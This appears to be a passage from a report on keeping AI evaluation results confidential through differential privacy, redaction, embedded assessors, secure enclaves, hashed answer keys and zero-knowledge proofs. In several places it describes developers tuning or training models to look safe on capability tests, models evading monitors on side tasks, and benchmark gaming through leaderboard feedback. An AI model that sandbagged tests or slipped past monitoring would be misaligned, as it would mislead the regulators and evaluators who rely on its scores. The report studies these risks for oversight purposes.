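Differential privacy works best when a dataset has many records, each record must stay secret, and the overall finding can be public. There are too few frontier model developers to meet the first condition, but some other parts of evaluation work fit well. The secret may be one volunteer's result in an uplift study, whether an employee reported a concern, how an expert labelled one conversation, or the content of one question in a private test.

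### Volunteers in an uplift study

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a summer 2025 study that gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks. The volunteers worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. A volunteer might not want a future employer to know that they succeeded, or that they were one of the four people in the internet-only group who admitted occasionally using AI. Noise does not need to hide whether AI helped, because the study was meant to find that out.

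Sun and Reiter (2025), in *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes*, work out the noise for trials like this, where each participant either succeeds or fails. They treat each group's size and membership as public, so changing one person's result changes only one group's success count, by 1. An evaluator can therefore add noise of scale 1/ε to each count for a total privacy loss of ε.

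Suppose a trial has 200 people, 100 in each arm, and a model raises the true success rate from 40% to 60%. The difference between the arms has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Without privacy noise, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 89% chance of detecting the uplift. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points in each arm's rate and 2 points in the difference, which lowers the chance of detection to 86%. At ε = 0.1, the chance falls to 22%.

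As with short tests, the noise costs small trials more accuracy.

| People per arm | Sampling error in the difference | Noise in the difference, ε = 1 | Chance of detecting the uplift, exact | With noise | Extra people per arm to make up for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points | 2 points | 89% | 86% | 8 |
| 25 | 14 points | 8 points | 41% | 34% | 7 |
| 10 | 22 points | 20 points | 22% | 16% | 6 |

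The last column is nearly constant, so privacy at ε = 1 requires about the same number of extra recruits whatever the trial's size. Eight more people is only an 8% increase for an arm of 100, but six more is a 60% increase for an arm of 10. Some studies are this small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a science background for its written tasks and 47 with one for its coding tasks.

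Large effects can remain clear after the noise is added. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). A trial with 100 people per arm would give a similar result if 67 succeeded with a model and 30 without, with an interval of about 2.6 to 8.6. Noise at ε = 1 would widen that only to about 2.5 to 8.8. At ε = 0.1 the interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 32, so the result would be consistent with the models making no difference.

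Noise can more easily change the conclusion when a result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group grew cells successfully, with a p-value of 0.059. One more success in the AI group would have brought the p-value below the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the researchers had published the counts with noise at ε = 1, a reader who treated them as exact would have calculated a p-value below 0.05 about 36% of the time.

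Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The noise would have put the AI group ahead 18% of the time and produced a tie another 18%. This would have mattered little, since the exact counts did not differ significantly.

Adding noise directly to the p-value is much worse. Sun and Reiter show that one person's result can change a p-value by at least 0.5, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.7 on a number between 0 and 1. They recommend publishing noisy counts instead, then calculating how likely each possible pair of true counts is and what p-value each pair would give. This produces a range of plausible p-values. If the range is too wide, an analyst can decline to draw a conclusion or use more of the privacy budget.

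The privacy budget runs out quickly if a trial reports many outcomes. *Assessing Utility of Differential Privacy for RCTs* (2023) points out that comparing the average result in the two groups is often enough in a randomised trial. But Hong and colleagues reported success rates for five tasks, and tracked 22 smaller steps within four of them. Sharing a total of ε = 1 equally among the five tasks would add 13 points of noise to each difference, compared with about 8 points of sampling error for growing cells. Sharing it among the 22 steps would add noise with a standard deviation of 31 people to counts that cannot exceed 77. Researchers who want to protect volunteers this way therefore have to choose a few main outcomes and leave the rest unpublished or share them privately.

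### Whistleblowers and the audits they trigger

Employees of AI companies may notice a danger before outsiders do. European Union law requires confidential channels for whistleblowers, including those who report breaches of the AI Act. But if an auditor arrives soon after a confidential report and only a few employees knew about the problem, the company can still work out who reported it.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that the auditor choose partly at random whom to audit. They assume that the auditor is trustworthy and that the company sees every audit decision, knows the auditor's method, and knows about every report except possibly the one in question. Their method has four steps:

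1. The auditor keeps a separate count for each company of the reports received since its last audit.
2. At each decision, the auditor adds noise to every count.
3. The auditor audits the company with the highest noisy count.
4. That company's count goes back to zero, with fresh noise from then on.

Each report is one record, and the published output is the whole sequence of audits. The guarantee is (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0, so one report can change the probability of any sequence of audits by at most δ. Suppose a company starts from even odds on whether an employee filed a report. At δ = 0.1, its guess after seeing the audits can be right at most 55% of the time. The protection weakens if one person files several reports, and with three the limit rises to 65%.

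Richter and Kusner's noise follows a normal distribution, so it avoids the complete failures that a δ of 0.1 would normally allow. At the scale they specify for δ = 0.1, the noise also satisfies the usual definition with ε = 1 and a δ of about 0.000003.

Richter and Kusner use a method for continual counting, which adds noise to each running total and reuses earlier noise in a weighted way. If the auditor added independent noise to each total, the company could average it away, because a report stays in the total for many decisions. The required noise grows very slowly with the number of decisions. At δ = 0.1, the basic noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 reports for 100 planned decisions and 7.2 for 1,000.

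Economists had earlier suggested randomised response for protecting whistleblowers. Applied to audits, it means that the auditor picks a company at random with probability p, and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. Suppose there are C companies and no reports. Each company then has a 1/C chance of an audit. If one employee files a report about company A, its chance rises to

(1 − p) + p/C

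The guarantee allows a rise of at most δ, so p must be at least 1 − δC/(C − 1). With four companies and δ = 0.1, that is 87%. The auditor can therefore follow the reports in only 13% of its decisions, even if 20 people report the same company, because the rule treats one report and 20 reports alike. With noisy counts, one report has little effect on the decision, but 20 usually determine it.

The table shows how often each method picks the right company at the first of 100 planned decisions when all the reports concern one of the four companies and δ = 0.1. An auditor who ignored the reports would be right 25% of the time.

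| Reports about the company | Randomised response, at best | Noisy counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 29% |
| 3 | 35% | 39% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% |
| 20 | 35% | 97% |

An auditor that uses noisy counts of reports to decide which AI company to investigate first chooses much better when there are many reports. The number of reports matters more than the number of companies. But the auditor might get only two or three reports about a serious problem, and its choice would then be close to random and often wrong.

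Richter and Kusner tested the method in simulations because they could not get data from real audits. In one, an auditor made 1,000 decisions about 50 organisations at δ = 0.1. One organisation drew an average of one report per decision and the others 0.2 each. An auditor using the noisy counts resolved almost as many pending reports per audit as one with no privacy protection, while an auditor using randomised response resolved far fewer.

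The comparison was somewhat unfair to randomised response. The simulated version followed the reports in only about one in 9,500 decisions, although another proof in the paper allows one in 500. But the paper also proves that no version could follow them in more than about one in ten, so randomised response would probably have lost a fairer test too.

The privacy guarantee covers only the choice of whom to audit. An auditor who asks only about the subject of the report will still cast suspicion on the few people who knew about it.

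### What an exact accuracy curve reveals

Suppose a developer tests a classifier, a program that flags dangerous requests, on conversations that experts have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer can flag every conversation that scores above a chosen threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful conversations flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged, at every possible threshold.

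As the classifier's threshold drops below each conversation's score, the ROC curve moves up one step if the conversation is harmful and right one step if it is harmless. If an exact curve for five conversations goes up, up, right, up, right, then their labels from highest score to lowest are harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless. Anyone who has the conversations and can run the classifier can therefore recover every label, provided no two scores are equal.

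*Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) describes an attacker who knows every label except one and tries both possibilities to see which gives the published curve. According to *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), Matthews and Harel accurately reproduced the data behind a curve from the curve and part of the data.

Boyd, Lantz and Page (2015), in *Differential privacy for classifier evaluation*, point out that training a classifier with differential privacy does not prevent this leak, because it comes from the test data. They developed private versions of two summary measures, average precision and the area under the ROC curve. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

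*Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* reports that Boyd and colleagues calculated the area using a symmetric binormal curve. This kind of curve assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow two normal distributions of equal width. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, the area is

Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal probability used earlier. At d = 2 the area is 0.92. A single number fixes the whole curve, so the developer has much less to protect than if it published every step. The cost is that the curve will be wrong if the scores do not follow this pattern.

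The amount of noise depends on how many conversations of the rarer kind the test includes. If only 20 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, changing the score of one harmful conversation can move the area under the curve by 0.05. Laplace noise at ε = 1 then has a standard deviation of at least 0.07, enough that readers could mistake a mediocre classifier for a good one. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so a developer would need to collect many more of them to make this method practical.

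Later researchers have returned to publishing the full curve. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) does this for data spread across several organisations and warns that errors are large when each contributor adds its own noise.

### Hidden tests that developers can query many times

A developer can fit a model to a hidden test without seeing any of the questions. If the developer gets a score after every change to the model and keeps only the changes that raise it, some of the improvement will come from quirks of those questions. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer might instead keep the changes that lower the score, until the model looks safe only on that test.

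Differential privacy prevents this because a private answer hardly depends on any one question, so the developer cannot learn the quirks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a "reusable holdout". When the developer submits a model, the paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the model's average scores on two sets of questions of the same kind, a practice set that the developer can see and a hidden set.

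- If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the hidden score is similar.
- If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with Laplace noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold itself also has noise, so that a developer cannot find the hidden score by creeping up on it. With n hidden questions, a budget of B and noise of scale σ, the whole exchange has

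ε = 2B/(σn)

This does not depend on the number of submissions, because the developer uses up the budget only when a model has overfitted, meaning it does well on the practice set for reasons that do not apply to other data.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data. They generated 10,000 practice records and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no program could be expected to predict the label more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst used the hidden set to confirm which attributes seemed related to the label, then chose the 500 with the strongest apparent relationship in the practice set. The resulting program scored over 63% on the hidden set. When the analyst could use the hidden set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were actually related to the label, and the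 analyst still found a good program using Thresholdout.

Dangerous-capability tests are too short for the formal guarantee. The theorem requires over 5 million hidden questions to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. About 1,700 questions would be enough for 100 models chosen in advance. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less noise, but 280 questions is far fewer than 10,000. The practice set is another obstacle, because a realistic one for a weapons test would itself be hazardous.

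*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for competitions, which updates a competitor's score only when a new entry clearly beats their previous best. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this method as more accurate than Thresholdout for leaderboards. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) further improves its accuracy by adding randomness.

Ordinary competitions may not need either method. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of serious overfitting in over 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants in these contests repeatedly saw their scores on one hidden set, but scores on a fresh set determined the winner.

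Those contests ranked entrants by a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that a leaderboard is easier to exploit if it also reports scores by task. In the paper's simulation, an attacker submits thousands of programs, each of which randomly picks one of two existing models to answer each question. The attacker uses the leaderboard's feedback to choose which programs to keep, then combines them by majority vote.

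Across four language-model benchmarks, when the leaderboard showed task scores, the final program came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones 95% of the time. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, this happened 49% of the time. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rates were 99% and 1%. The final program never came first on the fresh questions.

Allouah and Duchi also prove that with a fixed number of tasks, the number of questions needed for reliable scores can grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once there are enough tasks, that number must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. In that case, going from 1,000 submissions to a million requires about 32 times as many questions, instead of twice as many. They propose a version of the Ladder with differentially private noise, but they leave open how often normal model development causes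 the problem.

No current leaderboard or dangerous-capability evaluator appears to use the reusable holdout. Blum and Hardt noted that competition organisers often just round scores and limit how often people can resubmit. LiveBench, one of the benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly replaces its questions.

A government institute has even less need for noise here, because it decides who takes its tests and how often. The simulated attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, while the UK AI Security Institute had tested a little over 30 systems in two years. Such attacks would become a real danger if an evaluator let developers score every checkpoint automatically. Even then, noise would protect only the scores. Stopping a developer from copying the questions as they reach its model would take other tools, such as encryption.

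## How else can regulators get the results without the public getting them?

Encryption is one of several ways to keep parts of an evaluation secret without adding noise. Some hide the questions and the model used in a test, others limit what people can infer from the output, and the rest control who receives the output.

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They call protecting inputs "input privacy", limiting inference "output privacy", and controlling how people use the information "flow governance". They name differential privacy as the main tool for output privacy. They also list input verification, which shows where information came from, such as which version of a model an evaluator tested, and output verification, which shows that a computer ran the requested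 test.

Protecting an evaluation's inputs does not keep its results private. If an evaluator encrypts every question and then announces that a model solved 196 of 280, readers learn the same result as they would if the questions were public.

Bluemke and colleagues also describe four obstacles to sharing information precisely, and a regulator will face all of them when it asks for evaluation results. The regulator can copy whatever it receives. A score may come bundled with details the regulator doesn't need. The developer can edit a result before sending it. And if an overseer sees everything to prevent these problems, someone has to oversee the overseer.

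### Two versions of the same report

The simplest approach is to write a full report and remove the sensitive passages from the public version. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows this (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A large developer releasing a new model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

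The developer must keep the unredacted report, but nothing in this section requires the developer to send it to the state. The state receives summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months. A California official who wants an exact score may therefore have no more information than the public, unless some other legal power applies.

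The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers. Article 91 lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and further information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and request access through an API or to the source code, if that information is not enough to check compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. These powers took effect in August 2026 and allow the Commission to produce its own score instead of relying on the developer's.

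A stored original is useful only if the developer has not altered it. The developer could prove this by publishing a hash of the full report on the day of release. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If a regulator demanded the original four years later, anyone with the file could hash it again and compare the two strings.

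The developer would first have to add a long random string to the file. Suppose the only redaction is a whole-number score between 0% and 100%. Without the random string, a reader could fill in each of the 101 possible scores, hash each version and see which one matched.

Redaction can also fail when readers can calculate the missing score from the published ones. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 182 of 280 questions, gives exact scores for 13 of the 14 topics, and redacts the score for acquiring weapons materials. If the 13 published scores add up to 166, readers can subtract to find that the model solved 16 of the 20 questions on the redacted topic. Statistical offices deal with this by removing a second figure, so that readers can work out only the sum of the two.

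### Does redaction mislead readers?

Outsiders usually can't judge what a redaction hides, but METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has compared several of Anthropic's public risk reports with private information. Its findings differ a good deal between reports.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that the Claude Opus 4.6 model would take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The removed passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

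Some of the more interesting information was never in the report. Anthropic gave it to METR privately, in answers to more than two dozen questions. For example, it disclosed that a scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. It also said that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. A rule about redactions doesn't cover facts like these, because there is no passage to redact.

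It also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. METR found that another Anthropic report from February 2026, on the risk of AI automating research, had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of a staff survey. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

Redactions mattered more in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

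The same report shows how a true statement can mislead when a figure is close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

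In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The first phrase is vaguer, but it doesn't imply that the evidence had settled which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. A noisy figure published with its margin of error would have had the same advantage.

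METR published its own study of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day in November. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

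That right is an improvement on METR's earlier industry-wide pilot, in which companies could remove details without readers knowing. Readers of the November study know how much is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion and have to decide how much to trust METR.

### Assessors inside the company

These reviews depended on what Anthropic chose to send. In October 2026 it gave a METR team broader access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

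Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms vary:

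- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.
- Transluce has a six-week pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

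OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

An assessor who works inside a company can check a developer's claim by examining the questions, the individual runs and the elicitation. But assessors work under contract with the companies and have no legal power to demand anything. Unless a contract lets them pass on the confidential version of their report, a government department sees the same redacted version as everybody else. A regulator that wanted the exact figures could ask for a right to receive the full version, under the same duty of confidentiality.

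### A test that neither side can read

An embedded assessor still sees the company's secrets, and a company that runs an outsider's test on its own servers sees the questions. A secure enclave can keep both hidden. It is a processor, or part of one, that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The chip also creates a temporary key every time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Before anyone sends in data, the chip produces a signed hash of all the software it is running, a step called attestation. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with that of the software they expect.

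Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how a developer and an evaluator can use this to run a test together:

1. They agree on a test, and one of them rents the machine. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each of them asks the enclave for its signed hash and sends nothing if the hash is wrong.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
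4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
5. Each reviews the other's code. Either may hide proprietary parts, but the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever of them they have agreed should get it.

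A regulator could take the evaluator's place, or the parties could name the regulator as a recipient of the result. Either way, it would get the exact score.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a tiny first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's private questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The institute could also see the model's design, which would not be acceptable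 for a commercial model.

The trial therefore tested the procedure more than the security, since neither side had a real secret to lose.

### Google's double-blind test

The second trial used a real proprietary model and real private questions. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues believe this was the first time that one organisation's frontier-class model was tested on another's closed benchmark with both kept secret.

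The model ran on a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, with 80 gigabytes of memory. The paper says the enclave adds under 5% to the computing required, but takes this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia. The paper does not give the number of questions or the model's scores. The method hid the questions from Google, but AVERI, the evaluator, could see the model's answers because its staff decrypted and graded them.

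The trial also required more trust in Google than the design does in principle. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to the approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build process needs private signing keys.

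AVERI's assurance therefore rested partly on Google's good conduct, as it would have under an ordinary contract, although this arrangement made cheating much harder. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions.

Larger models will need many enclaves working together. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill at least 13 of these processors. OpenMined warned in a 2024 report that the timing of messages between processors could then leak information about the model. Agent tests are also difficult, because either a whole cyber range would have to fit inside the protected system or the enclave would have to allow the kind of outgoing traffic it is meant to prevent.

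Cryptographers can also hide inputs without special hardware. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, but Bluemke and colleagues note that it needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a meaningless fragment of the data, needs less computation but many more messages between them.

### Hashed answer keys

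When only the answers to the questions are dangerous, an evaluator can publish the questions with a hash of each correct answer, a method known as hashmarking. The developer asks its model a question, hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two hashes match. The developer gets an exact score without learning the answers to the questions the model got wrong.

Hashing the answers works only if they are hard to guess. If a question has four options, anyone can hash all four and see which one matches. The evaluator can slow guessing with a hash function that takes, say, one second to compute. Trying 100,000 technical terms would then take about 28 hours on one processor, but less than two minutes on a thousand.

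Guessing also becomes easier as models improve. If the correct answer is among a model's 100 most likely guesses, an attacker can identify it within 100 seconds. The published hash therefore lets the attacker confirm an answer that the model alone could only guess. The protection is weakest for questions that current models can nearly answer, and a dangerous-capability evaluation needs many questions of that kind.

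Each answer also has to be a short, exact phrase, which rules out laboratory plans and most agent tasks. Developers can train on the published questions. Because nobody else can read the key, an error in it could go unnoticed, and a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. But anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and check the developer's claimed score.

### Proving a score without showing the model

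A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that its model solved 196 of a particular set of 280 questions while keeping the model's weights secret. The developer would first publish a commitment, which works like the hash of a redacted report and fixes the weights without showing them. It would then run the model on the questions and produce a proof that weights matching the commitment gave the answers, and that the answers earn the claimed score. Checking such a proof is far quicker than running the test.

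Until recently this was impractical for large models. One earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a response came from the model a provider had committed to. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that FlashProve generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens (word fragments) a second on one H100 GPU. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving a response costs 70 to 95 times as much as generating it normally.

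Proving every token is practical for a question-and-answer test. If a model answers 280 questions ten times each, at 1,000 tokens per answer, one processor could prove all 2.8 million tokens in about seven hours. An attempt at a cyber range might use 100 million tokens, which the same processor would take ten and a half days to prove.

FlashProve covers only the step from the model to its answers. To prove a score, the developer would also have to prove the grading. This is easy for multiple choice, but if a second model grades essays, the developer has to prove that model's outputs too. No developer appears to have published a dangerous-capability score with such a proof.

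The proof hides the model from the regulator, but the developer still sees the questions, because whoever produces the proof needs both. An evaluator with a private test set would therefore still need an enclave. A proof also doesn't show how much effort went into the test, so a developer that used poor prompts, or trained its model to fail, could still produce a valid proof of its low score. It could also commit to a weaker model than the one it sells, though regulators could catch this by requiring proofs that its commercial responses come from the model it committed to.

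### How the methods compare

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Does the regulator get the exact figure? | Who can check the figure? | Who or what they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on a published score | Single results | All readers | No | Nobody, from the release alone | The evaluator |
| Redacted report | The removed passages | The public | Only if it gets the original | Anyone with the original and its data | The developer's choice of redactions |
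| Embedded assessor | Internal data and methods | The public, and usually the regulator | Only if the contract allows it | The assessor | The assessor and the access it gets |
| Secure enclave | Questions and model weights | The developer and the evaluator, respectively | Yes, if it is a named recipient | Both parties, by reviewing the code | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the software |
| Hashed answer key | Correct answers | Anyone who can't guess them | Yes | Anyone with access to the model | The author of the key |
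| Zero-knowledge proof | Model weights | The regulator and the public | Yes | Anyone with the proof | The cryptography, and the choice of model and prompts |

Noise is the only method in the table that always keeps the exact figure from the regulator, and the only one that mathematically limits what readers can infer about a single result from the output. A regulator that receives the score privately is not subject to the bound that ties its accuracy to an adversary's, but the secret is then only as safe as the regulator's staff and computers. The private tiers of the Frontier Model Forum's scheme have the same weakness.

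The methods also combine well. An evaluator could run a private test in an enclave, send the exact score to the regulator, and publish a verdict.

### Where noise would add something

An enclave protects the questions from the people who run it, but people who query it can still work out individual results. Suppose an institute keeps 280 questions and a model's answers in an enclave, and lets approved researchers ask how many questions of any given kind the model solved. Two researchers can each get a count that is harmless on its own, then subtract one from the other, as with the two totals that exposed question 47.

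The enclave could add noise to each answer and refuse further queries when the privacy budget runs out. With a total of ε = 1 for ten queries, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 14 test questions, or 5 percentage points. At a total of ε = 5, the noise would fall to 1 point, but the protection would be much weaker. Attestation makes the promise more credible because researchers and developers can both check that the software contains the limit.

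Restarting the enclave must not reset the privacy budget. The party that rents the enclave can switch it off, and a new enclave would start with a full budget unless it had a record of how much had already been used. Someone who restarted it 50 times and asked for the same count at ε = 1 each time could average the answers and round to the true count 99% of the time. The institute could prevent this by having both parties sign a running record of the budget, which the enclave would check before answering.

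For now, human approval limits repeated queries well enough. If each computation takes 28 minutes to approve, as in the 2024 trial, approving 100 would take nearly 47 hours. Noise becomes useful when software starts to approve queries automatically, as Trask, Messing and colleagues hope it eventually will.

Noise could also make it harder to work out a redacted score by subtraction. In the example with one hidden topic, suppose the developer adds noise at ε = 1 to each of the 13 published topic scores and to the total. Subtracting the topic scores from the total then gives an estimate of the hidden score whose error has a standard deviation of 5.3 questions out of 20. A reader trying to tell a score of 16 from a score of 8 would be right about 78% of the time, instead of always. The total would be off by only about half a percentage point. A California developer that added noise should disclose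 it, since SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Contributors can also use an enclave to get the smaller error of the central model of differential privacy without showing their records to a curator. They send their records to the enclave, which adds noise once to the total and releases only the result. Research groups could pool data on volunteers from several uplift studies this way. The method would help less with an average across four AI developers, which would need as much noise as before.
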